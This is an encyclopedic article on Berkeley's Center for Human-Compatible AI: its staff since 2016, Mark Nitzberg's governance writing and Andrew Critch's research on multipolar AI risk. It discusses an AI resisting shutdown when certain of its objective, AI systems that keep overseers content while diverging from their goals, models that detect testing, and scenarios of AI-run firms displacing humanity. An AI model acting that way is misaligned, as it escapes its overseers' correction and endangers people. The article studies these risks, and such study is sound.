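# The executive director and staff of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI since 2016

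## What is CHAI, and who has held its staff posts since 2016?

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a research center at the University of California, Berkeley, that studies how people can keep control of advanced artificial intelligence. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks, launched it in August 2016. CHAI's announcement, *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2016), is dated August 29. Russell has been faculty director ever since and sets the direction of the research. CHAI is part of the Berkeley AI Research Lab, the university's larger AI group, and has branches at Cornell and the University of Michigan.

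CHAI's staff are the people whose job is to run the center or to do research and engineering for it. Most people with a CHAI title belong to other groups. The professors hold posts in university departments and supervise research. Affiliates are scholars and writers who collaborate without pay. Doctoral students work toward a degree under one of the professors, and postdocs, whom CHAI usually calls research fellows, come for a limited time after finishing their doctorates. These groups are easy to confuse with the staff because CHAI's best-known alumni were students. CHAI's *Our People* lists Rohin Shah (now at Google DeepMind), Adam Gleave (founder of the research organization FAR.AI) and Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety) as former doctoral students.

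CHAI's central idea starts from a criticism of the usual way of building AI, in which engineers give a machine a fixed objective and assume that the objective is right. In *Progress Report*, Russell (2020) proposed a machine that instead tries to satisfy human preferences, is unsure what they are, and treats human behavior as evidence about them. The mathematical version is called an assistance game, and its best-known example is the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell published in 2017. Suppose a machine is considering an action that is worth +10 to its user with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting alone yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off yields 0. If the machine instead proposes the action and lets the user veto it, the good case still yields 10 and the bad case yields 0, for an average of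 6. The machine therefore does better by letting the user switch it off. This assumes that the user knows which case holds and chooses correctly. If the user errs with probability *e* in either case, deferring is worth 6 − 10*e*, which is no better than acting alone once *e* reaches 0.4. The machine must also be uncertain about the action's value. If it has wrongly become certain that the action is worth +10, it expects no benefit from a veto, and Russell concedes that such a machine can still resist shutdown.

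### Money and size

The main early donor was Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* (2016) puts the founding grant at $5,555,550 over five years. Spread evenly, that is about $1.1 million a year, less than the $1.5 million to $2 million Russell expected to spend in the first year if fully funded, and far below the $7 million a year he hoped to reach later. Russell also had about $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust and smaller sums from other funders, including the Future of Life Institute and the US defense research agency DARPA. But most of that money already had a use, and Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce a center without substantial new funding. Open Philanthropy estimated a 50% chance that within two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and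 have a reasonably good reputation in the field.

The same funder gave another $200,000 in 2019, according to Wikipedia's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*. Gifts from organizations and individuals were still CHAI's main support when Russell wrote the 2020 report.

That report is also the best source for CHAI's size. In September 2020 Russell counted nine faculty investigators, 18 affiliate faculty, around 30 graduate students and postdocs, and a staff of five. Russell (2022), in *CHAI Progress Report*, gave the same numbers in April 2022, but they are probably not a fresh count, because the passage is copied word for word. It even refers to the center's "first four years", though CHAI was well into its sixth year.

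Even for 2020, the figure of five is hard to match to names. Going by the dates below, at least six people held posts that September: Mark Nitzberg, Andrew Critch, Martin Fukui, Caroline Jeanmaire, Cody Wild and Steven Wang. Perhaps Russell left out the research engineers or a part-timer. In September 2026, CHAI's people page listed three people under "staff", six under "researchers" and seven research fellows, but some of those entries are old, as explained below.

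### What the staff run

The largest regular job is the annual workshop. The first took place in May 2017. The fifth, in June 2021, was virtual and drew over 150 people. More than 200 came to the seventh, in June 2023, at the Asilomar conference grounds on the California coast. The organizers planned to invite about 250 to the tenth, held there on June 4–7, 2026, according to CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026).

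In October 2022, CHAI held a smaller event, its first with government money. The National Science Foundation paid for it, and 51 people spent a weekend in Berkeley drafting a research agenda for AI systems that engineers could prove safe. Russell (2023), in *CHAI Progress Report May 2022*, described the group as a mixture of AI researchers, safety engineers, philosophers, lawyers and others, including some government representatives. A companion workshop on ethical design met online.

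CHAI also takes interns. Founders Pledge's *Center for Human-Compatible AI*, a charity evaluator's recommendation, cites the internships, workshops and funding of graduate students as ways CHAI helps build the field. The recommendation relies on Open Philanthropy's opinion, so it is weak independent evidence of the center's quality. At least one intern, Steven Wang, became an employee and is among the research engineers below.

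According to CHAI, one of the three people it lists as staff is employed by the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) rather than by Berkeley. BERI is a nonprofit that supports university research groups working on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Critch helped to launch both BERI and CHAI. The BERI employee, J.P. Gonzales, is Russell's executive assistant and the clearest example of BERI's support for CHAI. Gonzales works within CHAI, handling administration, travel, events and publicity for Russell and the center.

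### Posts, holders and dates

A name on CHAI's people page shows that someone has held a post there, but doesn't prove that they still do. In September 2026 the page still listed the psychologist Tania Lombrozo as about to join Princeton "in July 2018". It included Livia Morris among the current researchers, with a biography that describes the CHAI work in the past tense, and George Obaido as a research fellow, with a biography that places him at the University of California, San Diego. The alumni list omitted Rosie Campbell, Fukui and Noor Brody, who had all left.

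In the table, a question mark means the date is inferred or rests on weak evidence. "Listed" means the person appeared on CHAI's page as a current member in September 2026.

| Post | Holder | Years | Next or other employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive director | Mark Nitzberg | February 2017? to present | Also interim head of IASEAI |
| Research scientist | Andrew Critch | From spring 2018; part-time, listed | Also Encultured AI |
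| Assistant director | Rosie Campbell | Late 2017? to 2019? | Partnership on AI |
| Assistant director | Martin Fukui | 2019 to unknown | Centre for the Governance of AI |
| Assistant director | Sarah Otis | Start unknown; listed | None known |
| Director of strategic research and partnerships | Caroline Jeanmaire | 2019 to 2021 | Doctoral study at Oxford |
| Senior scientist | Jonathan Stray | Visiting from April 2021, full-time from April 2022; listed | None known |
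| Postdoc, then research scientist | Justin Svegliato | By April 2022; listed | None known |
| Research engineer | Cody Wild | 2018 to 2021 | Google |
| Research engineer | Steven Wang | 2018 to 2021 | Master's study at ETH Zurich |
| Research engineer | Ian Baker | After April 2021?; listed | None known |
| Operations assistant | Noor Brody | Left by April 2022 | SimpleLab |
| Executive assistant to Russell | J.P. Gonzales | Start unknown; listed | BERI, throughout |

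Nitzberg's February 2017 start date comes from *Mark Nitzberg*, his entry on The Org, a website of professional profiles. Nothing from CHAI or Berkeley confirms it. SCAI's *Mark Nitzberg* (2025), a contributor page from a Singapore government conference, calls him the "founding" executive director. That rules out a predecessor with the same title, but he could have been appointed either at the launch or six months later. If The Org is right, CHAI opened without an executive director.

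It is not clear who did the administrative work in that gap. Open Philanthropy's account of the grant names Russell and seven other professors but no manager. The only other person known to have helped is Critch, who was on leave from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on AI risk. I think he helped informally under Russell's direction, but no document confirms this.

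MIRI announced in its March 2018 newsletter that Critch had accepted a position as CHAI's first research scientist. Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*, compiled by Issa Rice, quotes the announcement. Critch's part in CHAI's 2016 launch therefore came before this job.

CHAI's assistant director runs the center day to day. Campbell left the BBC's research department in October 2017 to take the job, according to a page from that department quoted in Timelines. Other accounts say she arrived in 2018. Both could be right, since the BBC page gives the date she left, not the date she started at CHAI. CHAI was calling her its assistant director in news items from late 2018. She then went to the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and civil society groups together, and in a forum profile she mentions continuing to advise CHAI on strategy and operations.

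Fukui, who trained as a lawyer, came next. The Org's *Martin Fukui* lists him as assistant director from 2019, in charge of finance, logistics, social media and donor relations. That start date is the main reason to think Campbell left in 2019. Fukui has also held similar jobs elsewhere, managing operations and events at the Alignment Research Center, another AI safety group, and organizing staff retreats for OpenAI. The Org still lists the CHAI post as current, but this is out of date. GovAI's *Martin Fukui* lists it as a previous job and describes him as coordinating a fellowship program in Washington for GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI. The 2024 copyright line on GovAI's page applies to the website, so it doesn't show when he was appointed.

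Sarah Otis is now assistant director. CHAI lists her without a biography or dates, so she could have taken over from Fukui at any point in a span of several years.

In the 2022 progress report, Russell first writes that Jonathan Stray was hired as a full-time senior scientist in August 2022, then, a few sentences later, that he joined full-time as a recommender-systems specialist in April 2022. The report is dated April 2022, so the August date is either a slip or a later insertion. The following year, Russell wrote that Stray became senior scientist in April 2022. April is the safer date for full-time employment, though he may have received the senior scientist title in August. Lawfare's undated contributor page, *Jonathan Stray*, also lists him as a senior scientist.

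Svegliato had joined as a postdoc under Russell by the time of the April 2022 report, and CHAI now lists him as a research scientist. It is unknown when his title changed.

Wild and Wang were research engineers at CHAI from 2018 to 2021, writing and running the code for machine-learning papers. Wild had been a data scientist in industry, where her work included building models to detect malicious files. At CHAI she co-wrote *Adversarial Policies* with Gleave and others. The paper showed that a game-playing AI can lose to an opponent trained to exploit its weaknesses, even when that opponent behaves almost at random. She then moved to Google Research.

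Wang had been a Berkeley undergraduate and then a CHAI intern. He credits his interest in AI safety to the career guide from 80,000 Hours, an organization that advises people on high-impact careers. He left for a master's degree in computer science at ETH Zurich, which he finished in 2023. After leaving, he kept publishing with the group and co-wrote a 2022 paper on *imitation*, a software library for training AI systems to copy demonstrated behavior.

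Baker is a software engineer with more than twenty years' experience. He co-founded a startup, built recommender systems at Dropbox and worked on keeping Wikipedia's editors engaged. CHAI describes his post as research engineer "with Jonathan Stray", so it is unlikely to have begun before Stray arrived in April 2021. His stated aim is to bring the software industry's engineering habits to academic research on AI alignment.

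Almost nothing is public about Brody's time as CHAI's operations assistant. Russell noted in the 2022 report that Brody had become a data engineer at SimpleLab, so Brody had left CHAI by that April.

### Changes up to December 2026

Nitzberg still appears to be CHAI's executive director. CHAI listed him in that role in September 2026, and no report of a successor had appeared by early December. In October 2024 he also became interim executive director of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), and a FAR.AI profile, *Mark Nitzberg*, gives both titles.

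In January 2026 CHAI advertised for an assistant research scientist to lead projects on AI safety and mentor doctoral students. UC Berkeley's *Assistant Research Scientist AI Safety Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2026) listed pay of $124,200 to $156,000 for one year, with a possible extension depending on performance and funding. CHAI's page showed nobody with that title in September. It also did not include Brian Christian among the research fellows, although he dates his fellowship from 2026 in *Research*. Christian, who wrote a popular book on AI alignment, had been an affiliate since 2020.

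## What has Mark Nitzberg done and argued as executive director?

Mark Nitzberg came to CHAI from computer vision and the technology business. His published work as executive director is mostly about governance and economics, with little on the mathematics of assistance games.

### From computer vision to CHAI

Nitzberg began studying AI in the early 1980s as what CHAI calls a "stowaway student" at MIT, which presumably means he attended without enrolling. He earned his doctorate at Harvard in 1991 under David Mumford, a mathematician who had won the Fields Medal for algebraic geometry before turning to vision. They studied how a program can tell which objects in a flat picture lie in front of others. Their paper *The 2.1-D Sketch* (1990) treats a picture as a stack of overlapping shapes. Where one outline stops against another and forms a T, the shape with the unbroken edge is probably in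 front. Their program searched for the stack with the lowest total penalty, which increased with uneven brightness within a visible region and with long or sharply bent outlines.

He then built companies and products in fields including portfolio optimization, online commerce, and film and theatre. He also co-founded Akvo, which The Org describes as a consultancy for international development projects. His last company before CHAI was Blindsight, which made assistive technology for older people and people with poor sight. He was its founding chief executive, and after Amazon's subsidiary A9 bought it, he became A9's director of computer vision products. SCAI also lists jobs at Bell Laboratories and Microsoft. None of these jobs was in AI safety, so CHAI seems to have hired him for his management experience and knowledge of the industry.

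### What the executive director does

The Org lists Nitzberg's duties as overseeing CHAI's operations and strategic direction and advising on the policy implications of technology. As described, these duties overlap with Stuart Russell's job as faculty director, but in practice Russell does much of the visible policy work. In the 2023 progress report, Russell and the staff reported hundreds of talks and media appearances by Russell in a year. They also listed his meetings with officials, including one at 10 Downing Street in March 2023, one with Singapore's minister of communication and information later that month, and several with the staff of US senators in April.

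Caroline Jeanmaire led CHAI's strategy for partnerships and external relations until 2021, so Nitzberg did not handle all of its outside relations himself. He may have taken over her work when she left, since CHAI now lists nobody with her title. CHAI issues its progress reports in the name of Russell "and staff", which makes it hard to tell how much of the planning and writing is Nitzberg's.

He has held several other posts alongside this one. CHAI calls him head of strategic outreach for the Berkeley AI Research Lab, though The Org describes the role as advisory. He has also directed technology research at the Berkeley Roundtable on the International Economy, a university group that studies how technology changes economic competition. He was also chief scientist of Cambrian.ai, a network that advises on new technology and business strategy, according to Quartz's undated author page, *Mark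 Nitzberg, Olaf Groth, and Mark Esposito*. His regular co-authors include Groth, who runs Cambrian.ai and teaches strategy at Hult International Business School, and the political scientist John Zysman, who co-founded the Roundtable.

### Books and papers

Groth and Nitzberg published *Solomon's Code* in 2018, written with the journalist Dan Zehr. They mainly argue that AI is changing people's values, whom they trust and who holds power, in ways that differ from country to country. People are handing decisions about health, money and relationships to machines, and how well this turns out for them may depend on their nationality, race or age. Groth and Nitzberg also expect large benefits in areas such as medicine and dealing with climate change. They propose an international charter for AI, modeled on Magna Carta, which governments, companies and civil society would draw up together. *The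 AI Generation* (2021) appears to be the same book reissued under a new title. SCAI describes it as examining how AI "reshapes human values, trust, and power around the world".

The obvious problem with a charter is enforcement. Countries that disagree about privacy or free speech can all sign a document that is vague enough, and Nitzberg soon made much the same point.

Zysman and Nitzberg (2020), in *Governing AI*, argued that policymakers were giving too much attention to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. They reasoned that a machine learning system finds statistical patterns in its training data, so it is reliable only when the problem is well specified, and that it lacks a toddler's or a house cat's feel for context. They concluded that governments should focus, at least for now, on the problems of narrow AI, such as biased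 algorithms, autonomous weapons and who gets the economic benefits.

They also thought that stating a goal like "avoid bias" settles very little. Someone has to decide what it means in practice, and the answer will differ between a hospital, a criminal court and a shop, because a mistake does more harm in some of these places than in others. They wanted governments to regulate AI together with the data and digital platforms it depends on. They doubted that countries would agree on much beyond general statements of principle. If they are right, the charter is less likely to succeed.

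The advice about general AI has aged badly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, July 2026) described autonomous agents in wide use and models that beat PhD-level experts on some tests of biological and chemical misuse. Nitzberg contributed to it. The advice about operational goals and separate rules for each sector holds up much better, since it doesn't depend on AI staying weak.

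In a second paper, *Algorithms, Data, and Platforms* (2022), Nitzberg and Zysman compared AI to steam power and electricity, which societies could not govern separately from everything built on them. They emphasized the large platform companies, which in effect write the rules for everyone's data and the systems that use it unless governments step in. This paper addresses concentrated power more directly than Nitzberg's other academic papers.

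Nitzberg also wrote a 2019 article for *Wired* with Groth and Russell, *AI Algorithms Need FDA-Style Drug Trials*. They asked readers to imagine two students who make a cold remedy that works but turns the people who take it into angry radicals. No regulator would let the students sell it to billions of people, yet social media companies release algorithms that can affect behavior on that scale without any comparable test. The three proposed staged trials, like those for medicines, in which a company shows that a system is safe in a small group before it reaches a larger one.

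I find the comparison persuasive as a reason to test, but less persuasive as a guide to designing the tests. A drug stays the same during its trial, while a company may change its algorithm every week. Some harms, such as political polarization, also come from many people using a system at once, and a trial on a few hundred users could miss them.

### Public statements on AI risk

In March 2023 Nitzberg and Russell signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and raised the possibility of people losing control of their civilization. Three years earlier, Nitzberg had told governments to concentrate on narrow AI. Signing the letter didn't commit him to every sentence of it, but it was still a large change from that advice. The release of ChatGPT in the intervening years may be enough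 to explain the change.

### IASEAI

IASEAI, where Nitzberg is interim executive director, is a nonprofit that aims to give civil society a voice in how AI develops. According to CDAC Network, a humanitarian group affiliated with it, IASEAI grew out of frustration that cooperation between governments had stalled after the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Russell chaired a steering committee from May 2024, and the association incorporated in November 2024, a month after Nitzberg's appointment. It now has more than 2,000 members.

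Its main public activity is an annual conference in Paris. The first took place in February 2025 at the headquarters of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Speakers on one panel discussed who decides when AI is safe enough, according to *The path to safe, ethical AI* by SRI, a University of Toronto institute. The organizers finished with a ten-point call to action, timed for the governments' AI Action Summit in the same city. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's pledges. In *IASEAI '25* (2025), an attendee from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy fairly criticized the conference for mostly gathering people who already cared about AI safety.

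The second conference ran from February 24 to 26, 2026, at UNESCO House, as Werner (2026) announced in *BABL AI to Contribute to AI Governance Workshop and Panel at IASEAI'26*. DFKI, the German AI research center, names Nitzberg among the organizers, and its researchers presented a design for containing AI systems. Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* reports that more than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended. International "red lines", things no AI system may do, were a major theme, according to the Jožef Stefan Institute's *Global Experts Gather in Paris for International Conference*.

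Red lines are also on IASEAI's list of policy goals for 2026, which its leaders presented to members in an online session that January. Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), an unsigned summary of the session, gives examples such as AI systems copying themselves, advising on biological weapons or impersonating people. Developers would have to prove compliance before release. Other goals are

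- a right to know whether one is dealing with a machine,
- privacy for conversations with AI,
- limits on autonomous weapons, possibly including a rule that binds IASEAI's own members, and
- protection of children from systems that make them emotionally dependent.

CDAC Network's executive director chairs a working group on the right to know. The association was also seeking liaison status with the standards body ISO and accreditation at the United Nations.

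Stellar Moments reports that IASEAI runs entirely on volunteers and takes no corporate gifts. The claim about volunteers is hard to reconcile with its income. The Future of Life Institute recommended $1,850,000 in general support (*International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*, 2025) and another $1,950,000 (*International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*, 2026), for a total of $3.8 million. Perhaps "volunteers" refers to the council and its working groups. The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit, so the money doesn't break the rule on corporate gifts, but it makes IASEAI heavily dependent on one donor with strong views.

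Nitzberg probably still leads the association, although his October 2024 appointment was only interim. Stellar Moments gives him the title in January 2026, as does a copy of Surf Wiki's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI* stored in June. The latest dated evidence is the Singapore document of July 2026, which lists him under both CHAI and IASEAI but without a title.

### The Singapore Consensus

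Nitzberg's involvement in this document began with its first edition. On April 26, 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on what AI safety researchers should work on. Russell was one of eight experts on the planning committee, which wrote a draft and revised it after several rounds of comments. Nitzberg was among the many participants who could comment. All contributed as individuals, and the text does not show who suggested what.

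The resulting paper, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), divides technical AI safety research into three areas. The first is measuring risk, which requires repeatable tests and secure facilities where outsiders can examine a model without being able to steal it. The second is building trustworthy systems, in which developers specify what a system should do, design it accordingly and verify that it complies. The third is control after release, through monitoring and the ability to intervene. The paper leaves out policy research, and its contributors accept that technical work alone won't make AI safe. They also encourage rival companies to share some safety findings, as Boeing and Airbus do, because an accident at one company can hurt them all.

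The 2026 edition followed a second meeting that May. Bengio and colleagues made society's resilience a separate fourth area, arguing that prevention was not keeping up with growing misuse and malfunctions. They asked for tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and for ways to check the AI systems that companies now use to supervise other AI. A companion report on agents sets out ten principles, including that an agent should have only the access it needs and that people should be able to interrupt it. The contributors also point out that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, so better research is of limited use if companies have no incentive to apply it.

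### How close is Nitzberg to Russell?

In works published under his name, Nitzberg mostly stresses present harms and the power of large companies and states. His support for work on loss of control appears mainly in documents he signed or contributed to alongside many others. Russell has made loss of control the center of his work for a decade, and Nitzberg differed from him most in the 2020 paper with Zysman. Nitzberg differs even more from Andrew Critch, who writes directly about human extinction.

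They agree most clearly that developers should have to show a system is safe before releasing it. Russell was still using the comparison with medicines in the January 2026 session, according to Stellar Moments. He suggested that a system that impersonates a person once a month might be tolerable, but that the limit for human extinction should be perhaps one chance in 100 million a year. He conceded that nobody can yet calculate such a figure for today's language models, because nobody understands how they work. A strict version of the rule would therefore keep those models off the market, which goes well beyond the staged trials of 2019.

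Russell and Nitzberg also both worry about concentrated power over AI. Russell told IASEAI's members that cultural disagreement over values troubled him less than the prospect of one company or country building its own values into the AI that everybody uses, a concern close to the theme of *Solomon's Code*. Among remedies, Russell put the most weight on legal liability, which would lead companies to buy insurance and insurers to demand safer products. He also wants computer chips that check for a proof of safety before they run a program. Nitzberg's proposals with Groth and Zysman rely more on negotiation between governments, companies and the public, and on regulating the platforms.

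## What did Andrew Critch work on at CHAI, and why does he think AI is dangerous?

Andrew Critch, CHAI's first research scientist, has worked mostly on what happens when many people and many AI systems depend on one another. He thinks this dependence could lead to human extinction even if each system does roughly what its owner wants.

### From algebra to AI risk

Critch studied mathematics in Newfoundland and Toronto, then earned a doctorate at Berkeley, where he applied algebraic geometry to machine learning models. As a student he also co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning and decision-making. After finishing his doctorate in 2013, he took leave from a postdoc in Ohio to build up the nonprofit, then worked for about a year as an algorithmic trader at Jane Street in New York. In 2015 he joined MIRI, where he worked on open-source game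 theory, the study of how programs interact when each can read the other's code.

Critch took leave from MIRI to help launch CHAI and BERI. He says his CHAI job began in 2017, earlier than MIRI's announcement suggests. His MIRI and CHAI jobs probably overlapped, since a paper he revised in May 2017 lists both affiliations. He worked at CHAI full-time until 2021, when he co-founded the company Encultured AI. In spring 2022 he became its full-time chief executive and cut his CHAI work to about one day a week.

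The company has changed its business since then. Tech Policy Press' *Andrew Critch* describes it as a small video game company focused on AI. *Andrew Critch*, a profile from MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, gives its trading name as HealthcareAgents. Critch was already spending most of his time there in December 2023, according to SCAI's *Andrew CRITCH* (2023). CHAI still listed him as a research scientist in September 2026, so he seems to have kept the part-time post.

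Critch also advises the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs donations toward work on humanity's long-term survival. The fund divides the money using a method he designed that combines several recommenders' judgments of how much good each grant would do. The fund has also supported CHAI, and it has conflict-of-interest rules.

### Sharing one machine between people who disagree

If two countries race to build powerful AI systems, each has less time to make its system safe than if they built one together. But they will share a system only if they can agree on whose wishes it serves. Critch (2017) treated this as a mathematical problem in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*.

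The obvious solution comes from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Each party's interests get a fixed weight, and the machine maximizes the weighted total. Critch proved that this can leave both parties worse off than necessary if they have different beliefs about the world. He looked for policies that are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one party, by its own estimate, without being worse for the other. Under any such policy, the machine chooses the action that maximizes

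*w*₁ × *P*₁ × *E*₁ + *w*₂ × *P*₂ × *E*₂.

Here *w* is a party's starting weight, *P* is the probability that party gave to what the machine has observed so far, and *E* is the benefit the party expects from the action, based on its own beliefs. The party that predicted better therefore gains influence.

For example, two parties start with equal weights of 0.5. One thinks there is an 80% chance of rain tomorrow and the other thinks 20%. If it rains, their weights become 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, a ratio of 4 to 1. If it stays dry, the ratio is 1 to 4. After two rainy days with the same forecasts, the ratio would be 16 to 1.

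Both parties agree to this in advance because each expects to win, as in a bet. In Critch's example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. With fixed equal weights, the robot cuts the cake in half and each gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to whoever guessed the color correctly, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

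The two parties can't both be right. If red and green are equally likely, each party gets 15 on average, which is worse than sharing. The policy is optimal only according to the parties' own conflicting estimates. In a long arrangement the shifts also compound, so a country with better forecasters could end up with nearly all the control, and a government that foresaw this might refuse to sign.

Critch acknowledged other gaps in the theorem. A machine that ignores one party completely also counts as Pareto optimal, so the theorem doesn't determine what weights two countries should start with. It leaves out what each could get by walking away, and it doesn't protect against a party that lies about its beliefs. It also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. In *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), Critch and Russell developed the result further and suggested uses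 in contracts, treaties and joint ventures, but they left open how to set fair starting weights.

### The 2020 research agenda

In 2020, Critch and David Krueger, who was then at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, wrote *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. It describes 29 directions for technical research that might reduce the risk of human extinction, each with a warning about possible harmful side effects.

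Critch and Krueger's central term is "prepotent" AI. A technology is prepotent if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and if no group of people could stop or reverse the change, even if they all agreed to try. A prepotent AI doesn't have to be smarter than people in general, just as a virus can kill a far more intelligent animal by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond. They named three abilities that might be enough: doing science and engineering better than all human experts together, copying itself very fast, and manipulating whole nations.

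Critch and Krueger then argued that most changes on this scale would kill everyone, because people need oxygen, liquid water, food and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines can work in space or under the sea. A prepotent system that nobody had tried to make safe would therefore probably leave Earth uninhabitable, much as a planet picked at random would be. The comparison with a random planet is weak, since engineers choose what they build and test it. They partly accept this, since they say the danger depends on how much coordinated safety work people do first, but they don't say how much would be enough.

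Critch and Krueger's agenda is best known for sorting its research directions by how many people delegate a task and how many AI systems they delegate it to.

| People | AI systems | Directions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | One | 12 | Learning a person's preferences |
| One | Several | 8 | Human supervision arranged in a hierarchy |
| Several | One | 5 | Shared control over running a system |
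| Several | Several | 4 | Stable outcomes among many systems that suit people |

Most earlier technical work on catastrophic risk dealt with one person and one system, as does the basic form of CHAI's assistance game. Critch and Krueger thought this situation wouldn't last, a view they called the multiplicity thesis. They expected that once a powerful system obeys one person, outsiders will want a share of the control and competitors will build their own systems. Its makers may quarrel over how to use it, and they will also want to sell copies.

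It is less clear that researchers must prepare for this in advance. One hopeful example is that governments agreed to stop making the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. But trading programs owned by competing firms caused the stock market "flash crash" of 2010. Critch and Krueger argued that it is wise to work on the technical problems before a crisis, though they made no prediction. Even so, 12 of their 29 research directions deal with one person and one machine, and only four deal with many people and many machines.

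### How competing companies could push people aside

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, described how this could end in extinction. "Multipolar" means that many powerful actors exist and none of them takes over the world. The main story, the Production Web, goes like this:

1. Software companies sell AI that can do managers' jobs. Firms that use it work faster, so their competitors have to use it too.
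2. Automated firms in mining, construction, energy and manufacturing begin to trade mostly with each other. Eventually they can supply everything they need without any human workers.
3. People benefit at first. Goods become very cheap and workers who lose their jobs get generous payments, so it is hard to show in court that anyone has been harmed.
4. Regulators can't keep up with the transactions. In one version, countries with strict rules fall behind and loosen them.
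5. People realize too late that the firms' aims are incompatible with human survival. By then the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them.
6. The firms use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch told the story several ways. In one version the software replaces engineers before managers, and in another the banks automate themselves instead of being bypassed. The ending is the same because competition pushes in the same direction whoever takes each step. He called this a robust agent-agnostic process and compared it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, whoever is in front. Shutting down or correcting one company's AI would therefore not be enough, and people would also have to reduce the pressure to compete.

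A later reviewer on the forum called the post one of the most important on AI risk but questioned its economics. Real companies can stay inefficient for years, and customers may object to automation. That could greatly slow the events the post describes, although it wouldn't change their direction.

### What the critics said

The most serious objection in the replies was that the story depends on ordinary alignment failure. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of alignment, thought the management systems were simply failing to serve their owners. If each system did serve its owner, she argued, people could ask the systems how to cooperate.

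Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, asked why the shareholders end up with nothing. He argued that an automated company that served them well would also compete hard and reinvest most of its income, but would eventually use its wealth for them. If oxygen ran short, it would try to secure some. He also asked why the company's chief executive program would not warn the board.

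Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. In his scenario, a company's board at first meets regularly with its AI chief executive to correct it. Then the meetings start to slow the company down, and the board tells the AI to act alone because competitors' AIs already do. Each board wishes they would all stop, but any company that stopped first would fall behind. Christiano answered that a system that keeps its board content while moving further from what the board wants is a standard example of misalignment. They were partly arguing about a word, but whether owners can keep control of a system without losing to competitors who don't try is a real practical question.

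Christiano thought the cost of looking after people would be tiny. He estimated that if the average investor saves 99% of income and you save 95%, your share of the economy will fall by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the loss is closer to a third, which strengthens his point. Critch agreed that the long-run cost was small but thought that small early advantages could still decide who wins. Companies and groups that care only about power might also cooperate more easily, since their aims are simple.

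Here Christiano asked for an example, and asked why production-minded firms would cooperate better across borders than governments do, since American manufacturers have no reason to give their methods to Chinese competitors for free. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less, and said he planned another post to clear up the confusion. This is the weakest part of his argument, because two firms can make a profitable deal without forming a coalition that overwhelms everyone else.

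Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, objected that a few powerful governments could force companies to stop. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produced roughly 40% of the world's output, and he thought AI and computing were even more concentrated. He argued that if these governments had honest AI advisers, they would learn of the danger in time and have a strong selfish reason to act. In reply, Critch put the chance of a "race-to-the-bottom on AI control/security/safety" this century, involving at least two cultures, at "≥10%". He gave the same minimum for a race that ends in involuntary human extinction. He gave a single AI or group "at most around a ~3% chance" of taking over the world. He said all these estimates had fallen a good deal over the previous three years because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss harms and governments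 were putting more pressure on the industry. The 10% figures are minimums, so they don't show how likely he thought extinction was overall. They also date from 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

Another story in the post describes a disaster that would be harder to prevent with better alignment alone. Two hostile countries build AI to watch each other's weapons and set it to retaliate automatically. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. Neither system rebels, but the policy of answering threats with threats turns an error into a catastrophe. Shulman responded to a similar case by saying that an AI good enough to be trusted with such decisions should be able to forecast the risk. That is reasonable if leaders wait for such an AI, but competition could lead them to hand over control too soon.

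Critch was arguing about where the next researcher should go, and he didn't want Christiano to stop working on alignment. Technology companies already want their products to do what they ask, so he expected them to pay for much of the alignment work. They have less reason to pay for research on how competing companies and countries can reach and enforce agreements. Kosoy and Shulman thought obedient AI could do much of this later. Critch's case is strongest if competition becomes dangerous before AI is good enough to help.

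### A taxonomy of risks, with Russell

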